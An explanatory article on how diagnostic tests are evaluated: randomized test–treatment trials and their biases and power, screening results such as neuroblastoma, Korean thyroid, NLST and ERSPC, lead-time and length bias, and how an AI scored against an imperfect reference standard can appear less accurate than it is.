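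Among women whose diagnosis was the same under either threshold, chance produced more large babies in the lower-threshold group than in the other (about 166 versus 149). Those 17 extra large babies almost cancelled the 20 fewer among the women whose care had changed. The researchers had planned the smaller comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, but they did not adjust its confidence intervals for the many outcomes examined. The lower threshold also had drawbacks, including more induced labours and more drug treatment.

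Many trials are too small to detect even a large difference. Hot and colleagues calculate that the swallowing trial would have needed 986 patients instead of 126 to have 80% power to detect the 6.4-point gap in pneumonia that it observed. Even 986 might not be enough, because the observed gap was so uncertain. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from 19 points in favour of the endoscope to 6 points in favour of the X-ray.

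### How the trials have fared

Few test–treatment trials find a clear benefit. In a sample of 103 trials, El Dib and colleagues found a significant result on any patient-important outcome in only 12. One of these was a difference in deaths, which 41 trials had measured. The other 11 were differences in illness or complications, which 63 trials had measured, and in all 11 the relative effect was larger than 20%. Small trials can reach significance only when the observed effect is large, so these results probably exaggerate the true benefit. Only four of the 12 trials were at low risk of bias from a lack of blinding.

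The remaining trials did not all report a null result. *Randomized clinical trials of the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies*, an earlier conference version of the survey by El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues, counted 44 trials with data on deaths. Two reported a significant difference, 14 reported none, and 28 did not state whether the difference was significant.

*Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes* (Siontis and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 50 trials from the six leading general medical journals and reached the conclusion in its title. In *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* (2017), Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues assessed all 103 eligible trials published in English from 2004 to 2007, a different set from El Dib's 103. They judged 101 of them to be at risk of bias, partly because of poor reporting. In 60% of the trials, the published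 account gave too little detail to show whether staff could have predicted a patient's assignment.

The trials were also small. Because most patients receive the same care in both arms, a test–treatment trial should generally be larger than a drug trial. Yet the median arm had 166 patients, compared with 425 in ordinary trials from about the same time. A quarter of the test–treatment trials excluded or lost more than 10% of their patients from the main analysis, compared with a tenth of treatment trials. The main outcome was often unhelpful too. In 38 trials it measured process, such as a treatment decision or its timing, and only four trials used death.

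Some researchers left out patients they should have counted. One trial compared two strategies for infertile women. Under the first, every woman had a laparoscopy, in which surgeons inspect the abdomen with a camera, before fertility treatment. Under the second, selective strategy, only women who failed to conceive after insemination had one. The outcome was whether the doctor changed the treatment plan. The published analysis counted only women who had the operation, and changes looked slightly more common under the selective strategy (56% against 48%). But that analysis excluded every woman who had become pregnant without needing the operation. Among all 77 women assigned to each strategy, changes were much less common under the selective one (17% against 40%).

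### Why a null result is ambiguous

Suppose a two-arm trial finds no difference in deaths. The new test may be no more accurate than the old one in these patients. Doctors may have ignored its results, or the treatment may not work. The trial may also have been too small, or the new test may have changed care for too few patients. Each explanation calls for a different response, such as abandoning the test or training the doctors, but researchers can't tell from death rates alone which explanation is right.

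Records of what happened during a trial can narrow the possible explanations for its result, as they did in the lung cancer trial where surgeons confirmed PET scans with the usual operation. Published reports seldom contain enough detail for this. Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017), in *Research waste in diagnostic trials*, looked for descriptions of four steps in the same 103 trials: the test, the rule for turning its result into a diagnosis, the rule for choosing a treatment, and the treatment itself. Even though a single detail beyond the name of the test or treatment was enough to count, only five trials described all four steps in both arms, and 13 described none in either. Another hospital could not use such a report to repeat the strategy or work out why it had failed.

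Expectations can distort the result further. A drug trial can use a dummy pill to hide who is receiving the real treatment, but a doctor usually has to know a test result to act on it, and often tells the patient. Five of the 103 trials blinded patients, and four blinded the treating clinicians. In a trial of MRI scans for suspected fractures, patients who knew they had received the newer scan were more likely to return their questionnaires.

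Researchers in one trial blinded the treating doctors. They compared the standard lung scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, with a strategy that used simpler tests first and scanned only patients in whom those tests could not rule out an embolism. Investigators who were not treating the patients read the simpler tests. If they ruled out an embolism, the patient had a sham scan and the treating doctor received a fake negative report. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues object that this removed the treating doctor from the decision, so the trial measured something that would never happen in practice. The objection is a good one, because how doctors respond to a result is part of what a test–treatment trial is supposed to measure.

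The diabetes trial avoided this difficulty because women and their clinicians learned only whether the diagnosis was positive, not which threshold had produced it. Doctors could therefore act normally without knowing a woman's group. This is possible when both tests lead to the same kind of report, but it is harder when one test is a scan and the other is a blood test.

### Proposed improvements

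The people who assess outcomes can often be blinded even when doctors can't. Only 21% of the trials blinded them, although doing so matters a good deal for outcomes such as pain and hardly at all for death. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues also recommend more detailed protocols and close records of which tests doctors used, what they decided and which treatments patients received. A detailed protocol makes the two groups easier to compare, but one that is too rigid will again make the trial less like ordinary practice.

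Another proposal is to correct the size of a trial while it is running. Hot, Benda and colleagues (2022), in *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study*, imagine a trial that compares Xpert, the sensitive tuberculosis test from the previous section, with microscopy, using a symptom score as the outcome. If 15% of the patients have tuberculosis, the trial needs 3,142 people. Halfway through recruitment, the researchers use laboratory cultures to find out how many patients have the disease. If it is 25%, more patients stand to gain from Xpert, so the required total falls to 2,012 and the researchers need to recruit only 441 more.

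The halfway check does not raise the risk of a false positive finding, because the researchers do not compare the two arms at that point. However, it requires a prompt reference standard result for every patient in the first half. If the cultures show that a patient whose test was negative has tuberculosis, withholding treatment until the trial ends is hard to justify. The method also assumes that the researchers guessed everything except the prevalence correctly.

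Elzner and colleagues adapted the idea to discordance trials. Halfway through, researchers calculate the success rate among all randomized patients, without separating the arms. In the hypothetical fertility trial, they had expected 53%. If the true rate were 35%, the number of discordant women needed would fall from 780 to 712, and if it were 70%, the number would fall to 658. These reductions are modest, and the calculation still assumes a ten-point difference between the arms. If the real difference is five points, the trial needs about four times as many women, but researchers can't tell this from the combined success rate. They can check the difference itself partway through, but they must then reveal the results by arm and apply a stricter test of significance.

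No adjustment can make a trial feasible if it needs more patients than anyone can recruit. Rodger and colleagues argue that tests should meet the same standard of proof as drugs. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues would first check whether a particular trial can be large enough and sufficiently protected from bias. If it can't, they would consider observational studies and modelling. Their position is more realistic for a small improvement in a test that rarely changes treatment.

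### When the test is software

Randomly disclosing test results is cheap when the test is a program that reads data the hospital already collects, whereas a second blood test or scan costs money and may hurt the patient. The program can read every ECG in the trial and send its result to the doctor in a random half of cases. For the other half, researchers can also wait until follow-up is over before running it on the stored ECGs. They still learn which patients it would have flagged, without anyone having to withhold an urgent warning.

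Researchers can then compare flagged patients whose doctors saw the alert with flagged patients whose doctors did not. Many of the alerts will still add nothing to what doctors already know. To find disagreements, researchers could ask doctors to record their own reading first and then randomize only the cases in which the program's reading differs from theirs. But recording a reading may make doctors more careful than usual.

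Doctors also learn from the program during the trial. A cardiologist who sees its answers for half of her patients may begin to notice the same patterns in the other half. The patients without alerts then benefit too, and the trial underestimates the program's effect. Suppose that alerts reduce the death rate from 30% to 20% among the patients they concern, but learning lowers the rate among comparison patients to 25%. The trial would then show only half the real benefit, and it would need about 2,190 of these patients instead of 590 to detect it.

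Researchers can limit this by randomizing whole clinics or hospitals, so that doctors see the program's answers for either all their patients or none. Six of the 103 trials from 2004 to 2007 randomized groups in this way. AuntMinnie's *More ultrasound cuts risks in pregnancies with less fetal movement* describes a recent trial without software that again used the ratio of blood flow in the baby's brain and the umbilical cord. Staff measured the ratio in all 1,815 women. At ten hospitals, clinicians saw the ratio and brought the birth forward if it was below 1.1. The other 12 hospitals kept it hidden. According to HealthDay's *cerebroplacental ratio better guides delivery with perceived less fetal movement*, 12% of the women in the hospitals that used the ratio had a bad outcome, such as a newborn's death or an emergency birth for fetal distress, compared with 15% in the others.

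Randomizing clinics instead of individual patients requires a larger sample, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that is between clinics. If *ρ* is 0.01, a trial with 100 patients per clinic needs about twice as many patients as one that randomizes individuals, and a trial with 1,000 per clinic needs about 11 times as many. Adding clinics therefore helps far more than adding patients at the same clinics. With only a handful of clinics, chance may also put the better ones in the same arm.

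The Scottish troponin trial used a variant in which every hospital eventually switched to the new test. This lets researchers compare each hospital's results before and after the switch, but other changes over the same years can be mistaken for effects of the test. Trials of software have a further problem if the developer updates the program partway through, because later patients then get a different test from earlier ones.

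## Which screening and imaging tests found more disease without helping patients?

Ultrasound scans of the thyroid, urine tests for a cancer of infancy and frequent chest X-rays have all found many extra cancers without reducing deaths from those cancers. Screening for ovarian cancer found some tumours earlier, and implanted monitors found many more irregular heart rhythms, but neither clearly improved people's health. Some tests for patients already under a doctor's care, such as MRI before breast surgery, have been similarly disappointing. Other tests have done better, such as CT scans of heavy smokers' lungs, which prevent deaths.

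### Why patients can seem to live longer

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms. Its supporters often cite five-year survival, the percentage of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, then running for US president, said his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States but would have been only 44% in England. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* attributes the gap to American screening, but adds that it would also be wrong to conclude that the screening saved lives.

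Screening can lengthen survival after diagnosis without delaying death, because it finds the disease earlier. This effect is called lead-time bias. Overdiagnosis raises survival rates further by adding patients whose disease would never have harmed them.

Suppose 100 people fall ill with a certain cancer each year. Without screening, 60 die of it within five years of diagnosis, including 20 who die in the fourth or fifth year, and the other 40 recover. Now suppose screening finds all 100 cancers two years earlier, but treatment works no better at that stage. Those 20 people still die on the same dates, but these are now more than five years after diagnosis, so five-year survival rises from 40% to 60%. If screening also finds 100 harmless tumours, it rises to 80%.

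| | Patients diagnosed | Alive five years after diagnosis | Five-year survival | Deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 40 | 40% | 60 |
| Same cancers, found two years earlier | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60 |
| 100 harmless tumours found as well | 200 | 160 | 80% | 60 |

The survival rate doubles although nobody lives any longer, and 100 people have treatment they did not need. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* criticizes an English target for 55,000 more people a year to survive at least five years after diagnosis, because extra screening could help to meet it without delaying any deaths.

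Length bias also makes screening look good. Slow-growing tumours can be detected for longer before they cause symptoms, so screening is more likely to find them. Suppose ten slow and ten fast tumours arise each year, and a scan can show the slow ones for four years before symptoms but the fast ones for six months. On any day there are about 40 slow tumours to find and five fast ones. Patients with screen-detected tumours will therefore do better than other patients, even if early treatment is useless. *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* describes overdiagnosis as the extreme form of length bias, in which the tumour grows so slowly that it would never have come to a doctor's attention.

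A randomized trial avoids these biases only if researchers count deaths among everyone assigned to each group. Survival after diagnosis is misleading even in a trial, because screening changes both when people are diagnosed and who is diagnosed. Researchers can also look for overdiagnosis by continuing to count cancers after screening stops. If screening only found cancers earlier, the unscreened group's total should catch up as symptoms appear. An excess of cancers in the screened group that lasts for many years suggests overdiagnosis.

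### Cancers that would have done no harm

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that often raises the level of certain chemicals in the urine. Doctors cure about 90% of the children who develop it before 18 months, but it is far more often fatal in older children, so early detection seemed promising. Kyoto began testing infants' urine in 1973. A study published in 1984 found that patients' survival had risen from 17.1% to 72.2%, and Japan extended the programme to the whole country (Katanoda, 2016, *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*).

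But some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment, and *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) points out that finding these makes survival look better than it is. Researchers therefore compared whole populations of children with and without screening, in Quebec from 1989 to 1994 and in six of Germany's 16 states from 1995 to 2000. According to *Population Screening for Cancer in High-Income Settings*, small tumours became three to four times as common where children were screened. Advanced neuroblastoma stayed as common as before, and deaths fell no faster than in places with little screening.

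Early figures from Quebec had already suggested overdiagnosis. *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?* reported that at least 134 children per million there were diagnosed before 22 months of age, compared with an overall risk in Canada of 126 per million before screening began.

The urine test detected tumours and doctors acted on the results, but most of the tumours it found did not need treatment. Dangerous tumours still appeared later. These studies did not assign children at random, and the disease is so rare that even very large populations provide few deaths to compare. At the old Canadian rate, there would be about 63 cases among half a million children. If half of those patients died, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a fall in deaths of more than about 50%. The unchanged number of advanced cancers is therefore more convincing evidence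 than the death rates.

Japan halted its national neuroblastoma screening programme in 2003. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* found that mortality from the disease among children under five in Osaka was lower in the later years of screening than before it began. But mortality was also lower after screening stopped, so something other than screening, such as better treatment, may explain the improvement.

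South Korea had a much larger episode of overdiagnosis. The country launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but clinics began to offer cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid alongside the official tests. By 2011 the rate of thyroid cancer was 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. Most of the extra tumours were small papillary cancers, a type that often causes no harm.

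*A decade of thyroidology* describes a study by Ahn and colleagues, who found that regions with more screening had more thyroid cancer, while mortality stayed low and unchanged. After doctors publicly raised the problem, diagnoses fell sharply. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports 46.6 cases per 100,000 people in 2006, 115.0 in 2012 and 63.5 in 2015, with no matching rise or fall in mortality. Complications of thyroid surgery fell along with the diagnoses.

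These figures don't come from a trial of thyroid screening, and deaths from thyroid cancer are too rare to rule out a small benefit. But diagnoses more than doubled and then nearly halved with no visible effect on deaths, which is hard to explain unless most of the extra cancers were harmless.

When doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, mortality among patients rises even if the number of deaths stays the same. If 100 of 10,000 patients die, the rate is 1%, and if doctors stop diagnosing 5,000 harmless cancers, the same 100 deaths make it 2%. This may explain a later finding that seems to contradict the earlier ones. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* followed 434,228 patients and found that their mortality from thyroid cancer was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. The study raises the possibility that doctors have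 since overlooked high-risk patients, but deaths in the whole population would be a better guide to whether they did.

The Mayo Lung Project's evidence on overdiagnosis is stronger in one respect, because the project was a randomized trial. Between 1971 and 1983, researchers assigned 9,211 male smokers either to chest X-rays and sputum tests every four months for six years or to usual care, which included advice to have the same tests once a year. *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results* reports that doctors found more lung cancers in the frequently screened group and that those patients lived longer after diagnosis. Their five-year survival was more than twice that of the control patients, according to Reich (2009) in *Cost-effectiveness of computed tomography lung cancer screening*.

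But the men screened frequently were no less likely to die of lung cancer. *Lung Cancer Screening* reports 122 deaths among them and 115 in the other group, or 3.2 and 3.0 per 1,000 men a year. Mortality still did not differ after a median of 20.5 years. The screened group had more operable tumours, but *Progress and prospects of early detection in lung cancer* reports that it had just as many inoperable ones as the other group. If screening had caught dangerous tumours in time, the number of inoperable ones should have fallen.

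Some people dispute that the extra cancers were harmless. *Cost of a 5-year lung cancer survivor* cites evidence that nearly all patients with untreated early lung cancer die within five years. This shows that many early lung cancers are dangerous, but patients who don't have surgery are often too ill for it, so they may not resemble other patients with early lung cancer.

The trial also had too few deaths, 237 in total, to reliably detect a reduction smaller than about 30%. Men in the control group were advised to have yearly tests, and some presumably did, which made any benefit harder to see. A later US trial assigned about 150,000 people to annual chest X-rays or usual care, and it too found no reduction in lung cancer deaths.

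### Dangerous cancers found earlier

Screening can fail even without overdiagnosis. Ovarian cancer usually causes few symptoms until it has spread, and more than 90% of women survive if doctors find it at stage I, while it is still confined to the ovaries. To try to find it sooner, researchers in the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) randomly assigned more than 200,000 women aged 50 to 74 to three groups between 2001 and 2005. A quarter had an annual blood test for CA125, a protein that often rises with the disease, followed by an ultrasound scan if the level was climbing. Another quarter had an annual ultrasound scan, and the rest had no screening.

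*Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up in the UK* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after a median of 16 years, women in the blood-test group had 47% more stage I cancers than unscreened women and 25% fewer stage IV cancers, which have spread to distant organs. Ultrasound alone did not change the stage at diagnosis. The share of women who had died of the disease was 0.6% in every group.

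Overdiagnosis does not explain the result, because about 1% of the women in each group developed the cancer. Screening hardly changed the number of cancers found at stage III, where doctors find half of all cases, so the number at stages III and IV together fell by only 10%. Some cancers that screening found at stage I instead of later were still fatal. Among women with stage I disease, 15% of those in the blood-test group died of it, compared with 9% in the unscreened group. Menon and colleagues think that these tumours probably had a poor outlook that earlier treatment could not change.

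The trial was large enough to make a substantial benefit unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. The death rate was 4% lower with the blood test (95% confidence interval, 17% lower to 10% higher). Treatment has improved since screening ended in 2011, so a similar programme might do better today.

Galleri, a newer blood test, has produced a similar pattern. It looks for chemical marks on fragments of DNA that many kinds of tumour shed into the blood. The first full results of NHS-Galleri, a randomized trial among more than 142,000 people in England, were announced in 2026. Adding three annual tests to ordinary screening did not reduce the combined number of stage III and IV cancers, which was the trial's main goal. Stage IV diagnoses fell by at least 20% in the second and third years, but there were more stage III cancers.

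The UKCTOCS result is a reason for caution about that fall, because stage IV ovarian cancers fell by a similar percentage in that trial and the number of deaths did not change. Menon and colleagues also cite an analysis of breast screening trials, which found no reduction in deaths in trials where stage III and IV cancers together fell by less than 10%. In trials where these cancers fell by at least 20%, deaths from breast cancer fell by 28% on average.

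The number of cancers found by screening looks much more impressive than the change in stage, but it overstates how many extra cancers were found overall. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that screening found 1,173 cancers in the Galleri group and 290 in the control group, a difference of 883. Counting all cancers, however doctors found them, the totals were 3,637 and 3,400, a difference of 237. Most of the extra cancers found by screening would therefore have been found during the trial anyway. The remaining 237 could be cancers that would have caused symptoms later, or overdiagnosis. The researchers will not know for several years whether the test reduces cancer deaths.

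### Irregular heart rhythms found by implanted monitors

The LOOP trial tested whether finding atrial fibrillation prevents strokes. The participants were 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 who had no known atrial fibrillation but at least one other risk factor for stroke, such as diabetes or high blood pressure. The researchers gave a quarter of them a small monitor under the skin, which recorded the heart's rhythm continuously for about three years or more. The others received usual care.

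*Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports that about three times as many people in the monitored group as in the control group learned that they had atrial fibrillation and started an anticoagulant. But a stroke or a clot in another artery occurred in 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A further analysis, *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, found no significant reduction in disabling or fatal strokes either.

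Screening probably failed to help because treating the newly found cases had little benefit. The evidence that anticoagulants prevent at least two-thirds of strokes related to atrial fibrillation comes from patients whom doctors had diagnosed in the usual way. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* points out that most of the episodes the monitors found were brief, and such episodes may seldom cause a clot. Few of the strokes in the trial came from clots that formed in the heart. If these accounted for one stroke in five, preventing two-thirds of them would reduce all strokes by only 13%.

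LOOP was too small to detect an effect of that size. Its participants had 318 strokes and other clots, enough to reliably detect a reduction of about 30% or more. The trial therefore shows that tripling the number of diagnoses does not greatly reduce strokes, but not that screening is useless.

A larger Swedish trial, STROKESTOP, found a small benefit. Researchers randomly assigned 28,768 people aged 75 or 76 to an invitation for screening or to a control group (Svennberg and Braunschweig, *Screening for atrial fibrillation*, 2021). Those who accepted recorded their heart rhythm twice a day for two weeks with a handheld device. The main outcome combined strokes, other clots, serious bleeding and deaths from any cause. It was 4% less common in the invited group, a barely statistically significant difference. Only 51% of those invited took part, which would have diluted any benefit. A short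 test like this one misses many brief episodes of atrial fibrillation, so it may be better at finding the patients who most need treatment.

### Tests for patients already under care

Better measurement does not always help very sick patients. Doctors thread a pulmonary artery catheter, a tube, through the heart into the artery leading to the lungs to measure blood pressure and flow there. After it went on sale in the 1970s, intensive care units adopted it without any trial showing that it helped. According to *Obituary*, a history of the device, doctors reportedly used it in 20% to 40% of seriously ill hospital patients in the 1980s.

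In 1996 an observational study linked the pulmonary artery catheter to a higher risk of death. Doctors tend to use it in sicker patients, so only randomized trials could show whether the catheter itself raised the risk. The largest, by Sandham and colleagues in Canada, appeared in 2003. *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques* reports that in this trial, patients with a catheter received more heart drugs and transfusions than those without one, but were no more likely to survive. In a British trial, PAC-Man, the catheter also made no difference to survival, and 46 of 486 patients had complications from it, such as bleeding or a punctured artery.

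Neither trial could rule out a modest benefit. About 8% of the 1,994 patients in the Canadian trial died in hospital, so it could reliably detect only a fall in deaths of about 40% or more. In PAC-Man, about two-thirds of some 1,000 patients died, and only a difference of about eight percentage points or more would have been clear. But several other trials also found no benefit. *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery* reports that US use peaked at 1.2 million catheters in 2001 and later fell by about 90% in several kinds of care.

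Heart surgeons still use the catheter widely, but observational studies of it conflict. *Year in Review 2025* describes a Korean study of 61,405 heart-surgery patients in which the odds of dying within a year were 19% lower with a catheter. An earlier review of seven studies, *Pulmonary artery catheter use and in-hospital outcomes in cardiac surgery*, found that the odds of dying in hospital were 57% higher with one. Differences between the patients who do and do not receive a catheter could explain either result. A pilot trial called PUMA, published in 2026, is an early step toward a proper comparison.

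For most people with back pain, an early scan does not lead to better treatment. *Imaging strategies for low-back pain* (2009) combined six randomized trials with 1,804 patients who had no sign of a serious cause, such as cancer or an infection. The trials compared an immediate X-ray, CT or MRI scan with usual care without one. Immediate imaging did not significantly improve pain or function in the first three months or after six to 12 months.

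The pooled trials were large enough to make a useful effect on pain unlikely. At six to 12 months, the largest benefit within the confidence interval was 0.15 standard deviations, less than most patients would notice. In the first three months, patients who had a scan reported slightly more pain, although this could have been chance. The results for early function were much less certain.

MRI shows more than an X-ray, but the extra detail may not help patients. In a Seattle-area trial, 380 patients whose doctors had ordered an X-ray for back pain were given either the X-ray or a rapid MRI. A year later, the two groups were about equally disabled. Ten patients in the MRI group had back surgery during that year, compared with four in the X-ray group. Those numbers are too small to show that MRI leads to more operations, but the difference is worth investigating.

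Surgeons hoped that the extra tumours found by breast MRI would help them remove the whole cancer in the first operation. *Comparative effectiveness of MRI in breast cancer (COMICE) trial* (Turnbull, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that assigned 1,623 women at 45 UK centres to have an MRI scan or no further imaging before breast-conserving surgery. The scans changed surgeons' plans, and 58 women in the MRI group had a mastectomy as their first operation, compared with ten in the other group. However, 19% of women in each group needed another operation or had an unnecessary mastectomy.

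COMICE had an 86% chance of detecting a five-point reduction. It could have missed a smaller reduction, but that benefit would have to be weighed against the extra mastectomies.

Most patients care more about whether the cancer comes back than about having another operation. In *Effect of Preoperative Breast MRI Staging on Local Regional Recurrence*, Bedrosian, Ballman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 319 women with early breast cancers of types that are more likely to return to have an MRI before surgery or not. After five years, 93.2% of the MRI group and 95.7% of the other group were free of recurrence in or near the breast. Bedrosian said in AACR's *Breast MRI May Be Safely Omitted From Diagnostic Workup in Certain Patients* that MRI probably found few extra tumours in these women, and that removing them made little difference. Most of the women also had chemotherapy and radiotherapy,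 which can destroy cancer that surgeons leave behind.

Bedrosian concluded that routine MRI before such surgery is not warranted. That is a reasonable default, since the scan costs money and can delay the operation. But so few cancers returned that the trial could not precisely estimate the size of any effect. The confidence interval ran from a 70% lower risk of recurrence with MRI to almost four times the risk.

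### Tests that did help

Besides STROKESTOP, three trials found a significant benefit from screening or scanning. The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) evaluated low-dose CT scans for lung cancer, the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) evaluated a blood test, and SCOT-HEART evaluated CT scans of the heart. Their results overlap with those of some trials that found no benefit.

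| Trial | Outcome | Change with the test | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Lung Project | Death from lung cancer | 7% higher | 17% lower to 38% higher |
| UKCTOCS, blood-test group | Death from ovarian cancer | 4% lower | 17% lower to 10% higher |
| LOOP | Stroke or other clot | 20% lower | 39% lower to 5% higher |
| NLST | Death from lung cancer | 20% lower | 27% to 7% lower |
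| ERSPC | Death from prostate cancer | 13% lower | 20% to 5% lower |
| SCOT-HEART | Heart attack or death from coronary disease | 21% lower | 37% to 1% lower |

LOOP's estimate is as favourable as NLST's but much less certain, because it is based on fewer events. UKCTOCS gives a better reason to doubt that a test works, because its confidence interval excludes a reduction as large as 20%.

Screening reduced lung cancer deaths in NLST, though it had not in the Mayo Lung Project. Earlier, small studies of CT had not settled whether it would save lives. *Pulmonary nodules and CT screening* describes a 1999 study that found suspicious spots in 74% of people and no sign of fewer deaths. In another study, 85% of the cancers were at stage I and the patients had an estimated ten-year survival of 88%, but lead time and overdiagnosis could have produced that survival figure without any benefit to patients.

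NLST, whose main results appeared in 2011, randomly assigned 53,454 current and former heavy smokers to three annual CT scans or three annual chest X-rays. Lung cancer killed 247 per 100,000 people a year in the CT group and 309 in the X-ray group. Deaths from all causes were also 7% lower in the CT group. The trial was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a 21% reduction in lung cancer deaths, so it was far better able than the Mayo trial to find an effect of this size. CT also shows smaller tumours than X-rays do, and surgeons could remove more of the dangerous ones before they spread. Menon and colleagues note that much of the benefit of lung screening comes from a fall in stage IV disease.

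CT screening causes some overdiagnosis. *Screening for lung cancer*, a systematic review from 2025, estimates about 63 extra cases per 100,000 people screened compared with chest X-rays, and 222 compared with no screening. In NLST, screening prevented about 312 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 people screened. Other estimates put overdiagnosed cases at 18% to 38% of the cancers detected. The scans also produce many false alarms, some of which lead to invasive tests.

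Prostate screening offers a smaller benefit with more overdiagnosis. The ERSPC study included 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight European countries. Researchers offered about half of them repeated tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that often rises with prostate cancer. Roobol, de Vos and Mansson (2025) reported the 23-year results in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*. About 1.4% of the men in the screening group had died of prostate cancer, compared with 1.6% of the others. Screening prevented one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited.

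The benefit took a long time to appear because prostate cancer usually grows slowly. Universimed's *Long-Term Outcomes from a Landmark Prostate Cancer Screening Trial* gives seven fewer prostate cancer deaths per 10,000 men after nine years and 22 fewer after 23. The researchers had set out to find a reduction of at least 20%, but the true effect appears to be smaller, and they could detect it only because the trial was so large and long. Even so, the trial could not show whether screening helps men live longer overall. If half of the men had died of any cause by then, chance alone could easily change that proportion by more than 0.22 percentage points, the reduction in prostate cancer deaths.

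PSA screening prevented some deaths from prostate cancer, but it also led to many unnecessary diagnoses. Doctors found 30% more prostate cancers in the screening group, and Roobol told Urology Times in *ERSPC 23-year data reinforce need for risk-based PSA screening* (2025) that about half of this excess was overdiagnosis. There were about 12 extra diagnoses for every death prevented. Treatment can cause incontinence and impotence, so whether screening is worthwhile depends partly on how a man weighs those harms against a small chance of avoiding death from the disease. It also depends on whether doctors treat low-risk cancers at once or only monitor them.

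SCOT-HEART found a benefit from imaging in people who already had symptoms. It randomly assigned 4,146 patients at Scottish chest-pain clinics to standard care alone or with a CT scan of the arteries that supply the heart. After ten years, 6.6% of the CT group had had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 8.2% of the standard-care group (Williams, Wereski and colleagues, 2025, *Coronary CT angiography-guided management of patients with stable chest pain*). The whole difference was in non-fatal heart attacks, and equal proportions of the two groups had died.

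The scan seems to have helped by changing which patients took preventive drugs, such as statins, since both groups had the same number of operations to open or bypass blocked arteries. In the tenth year, 56% of the CT group and 49% of the other group took such drugs. That seven-point gap cannot explain the whole result, because it represents only about 140 extra patients on treatment. At average risk, those patients would have had about 12 heart attacks or coronary deaths between them, but the CT group had 34 fewer than the other group.

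A better explanation is that the scans helped doctors give drugs to the patients who needed them. Early in the trial, the scan changed treatment for 23% of patients. Some patients with diseased arteries could start a drug, and some with clear arteries could stop one. Patients who learned they had diseased arteries may also have changed their habits. Chance may have exaggerated the effect, since the confidence interval almost reaches zero.

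A larger US trial, PROMISE, found no such benefit. It compared the same kind of scan with exercise tests and other tests of the heart under strain. Among 10,003 patients, 3.3% of the CT group and 3.0% of the others died, had a heart attack or another serious event, such as a major complication of a procedure. PROMISE had enough patients to make a reduction of more than 17% in these events unlikely, but it followed them for only about two years, which may be too short for preventive drugs to show their full effect.

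## How can a test or an AI be shown to be better than its reference standard?

Showing that a test or an AI is better than its reference standard requires evidence from outside that standard, such as which patients later fell ill or responded to treatment. Measuring agreement with the standard can't show this, because it counts every disagreement as an error by the new method. The cases worth studying are therefore those where the new method and the standard disagree.

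### The ceiling on measured performance

Suppose a panel of doctors answers yes-or-no questions about patients and is right in 90% of cases. If an AI is scored by how often it agrees with the panel, one that is always right scores 90%, while one that copies all the panel's answers, including the mistakes, scores 100%.

An AI's true accuracy can be higher or lower than the panel's by as much as the proportion of cases on which they disagree. If the panel is right 90% of the time and an AI disagrees with it in 6% of cases, the AI scores 94% against the panel's labels. Its true accuracy is 96% if the AI was right in every disagreement, and 84% if the panel was.

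Measured sensitivity can fall much further. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the reference standard has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The reference standard flags 80 of the ill patients and 45 of the healthy ones. A perfect new test flags only 80 of those 125 people, so its measured sensitivity is 64%. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients are ill, the same perfect test has a measured sensitivity of 25%.

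Doctors traditionally confirm an infection by growing the microbe in a culture, but a newer method, PCR, detects its genetic material. If culture is the reference standard, a positive PCR with a negative culture counts as a false positive. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* points out that these results may reflect real infections that the culture missed. Patel, Tsalik and colleagues (2023) make the same point about newer infection tests that may be more accurate than older ones.

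Researchers can correct for the reference standard's errors if they know how common those errors are. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, worked out a correction that also allows for differences between the people who interpret the results. The simplest version assumes that the panel and the AI make their mistakes independently. If the panel's accuracy is *r* and the AI's is *a*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

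agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), which gives *a* = (agreement + *r* − 1) ÷ (2*r* − 1).

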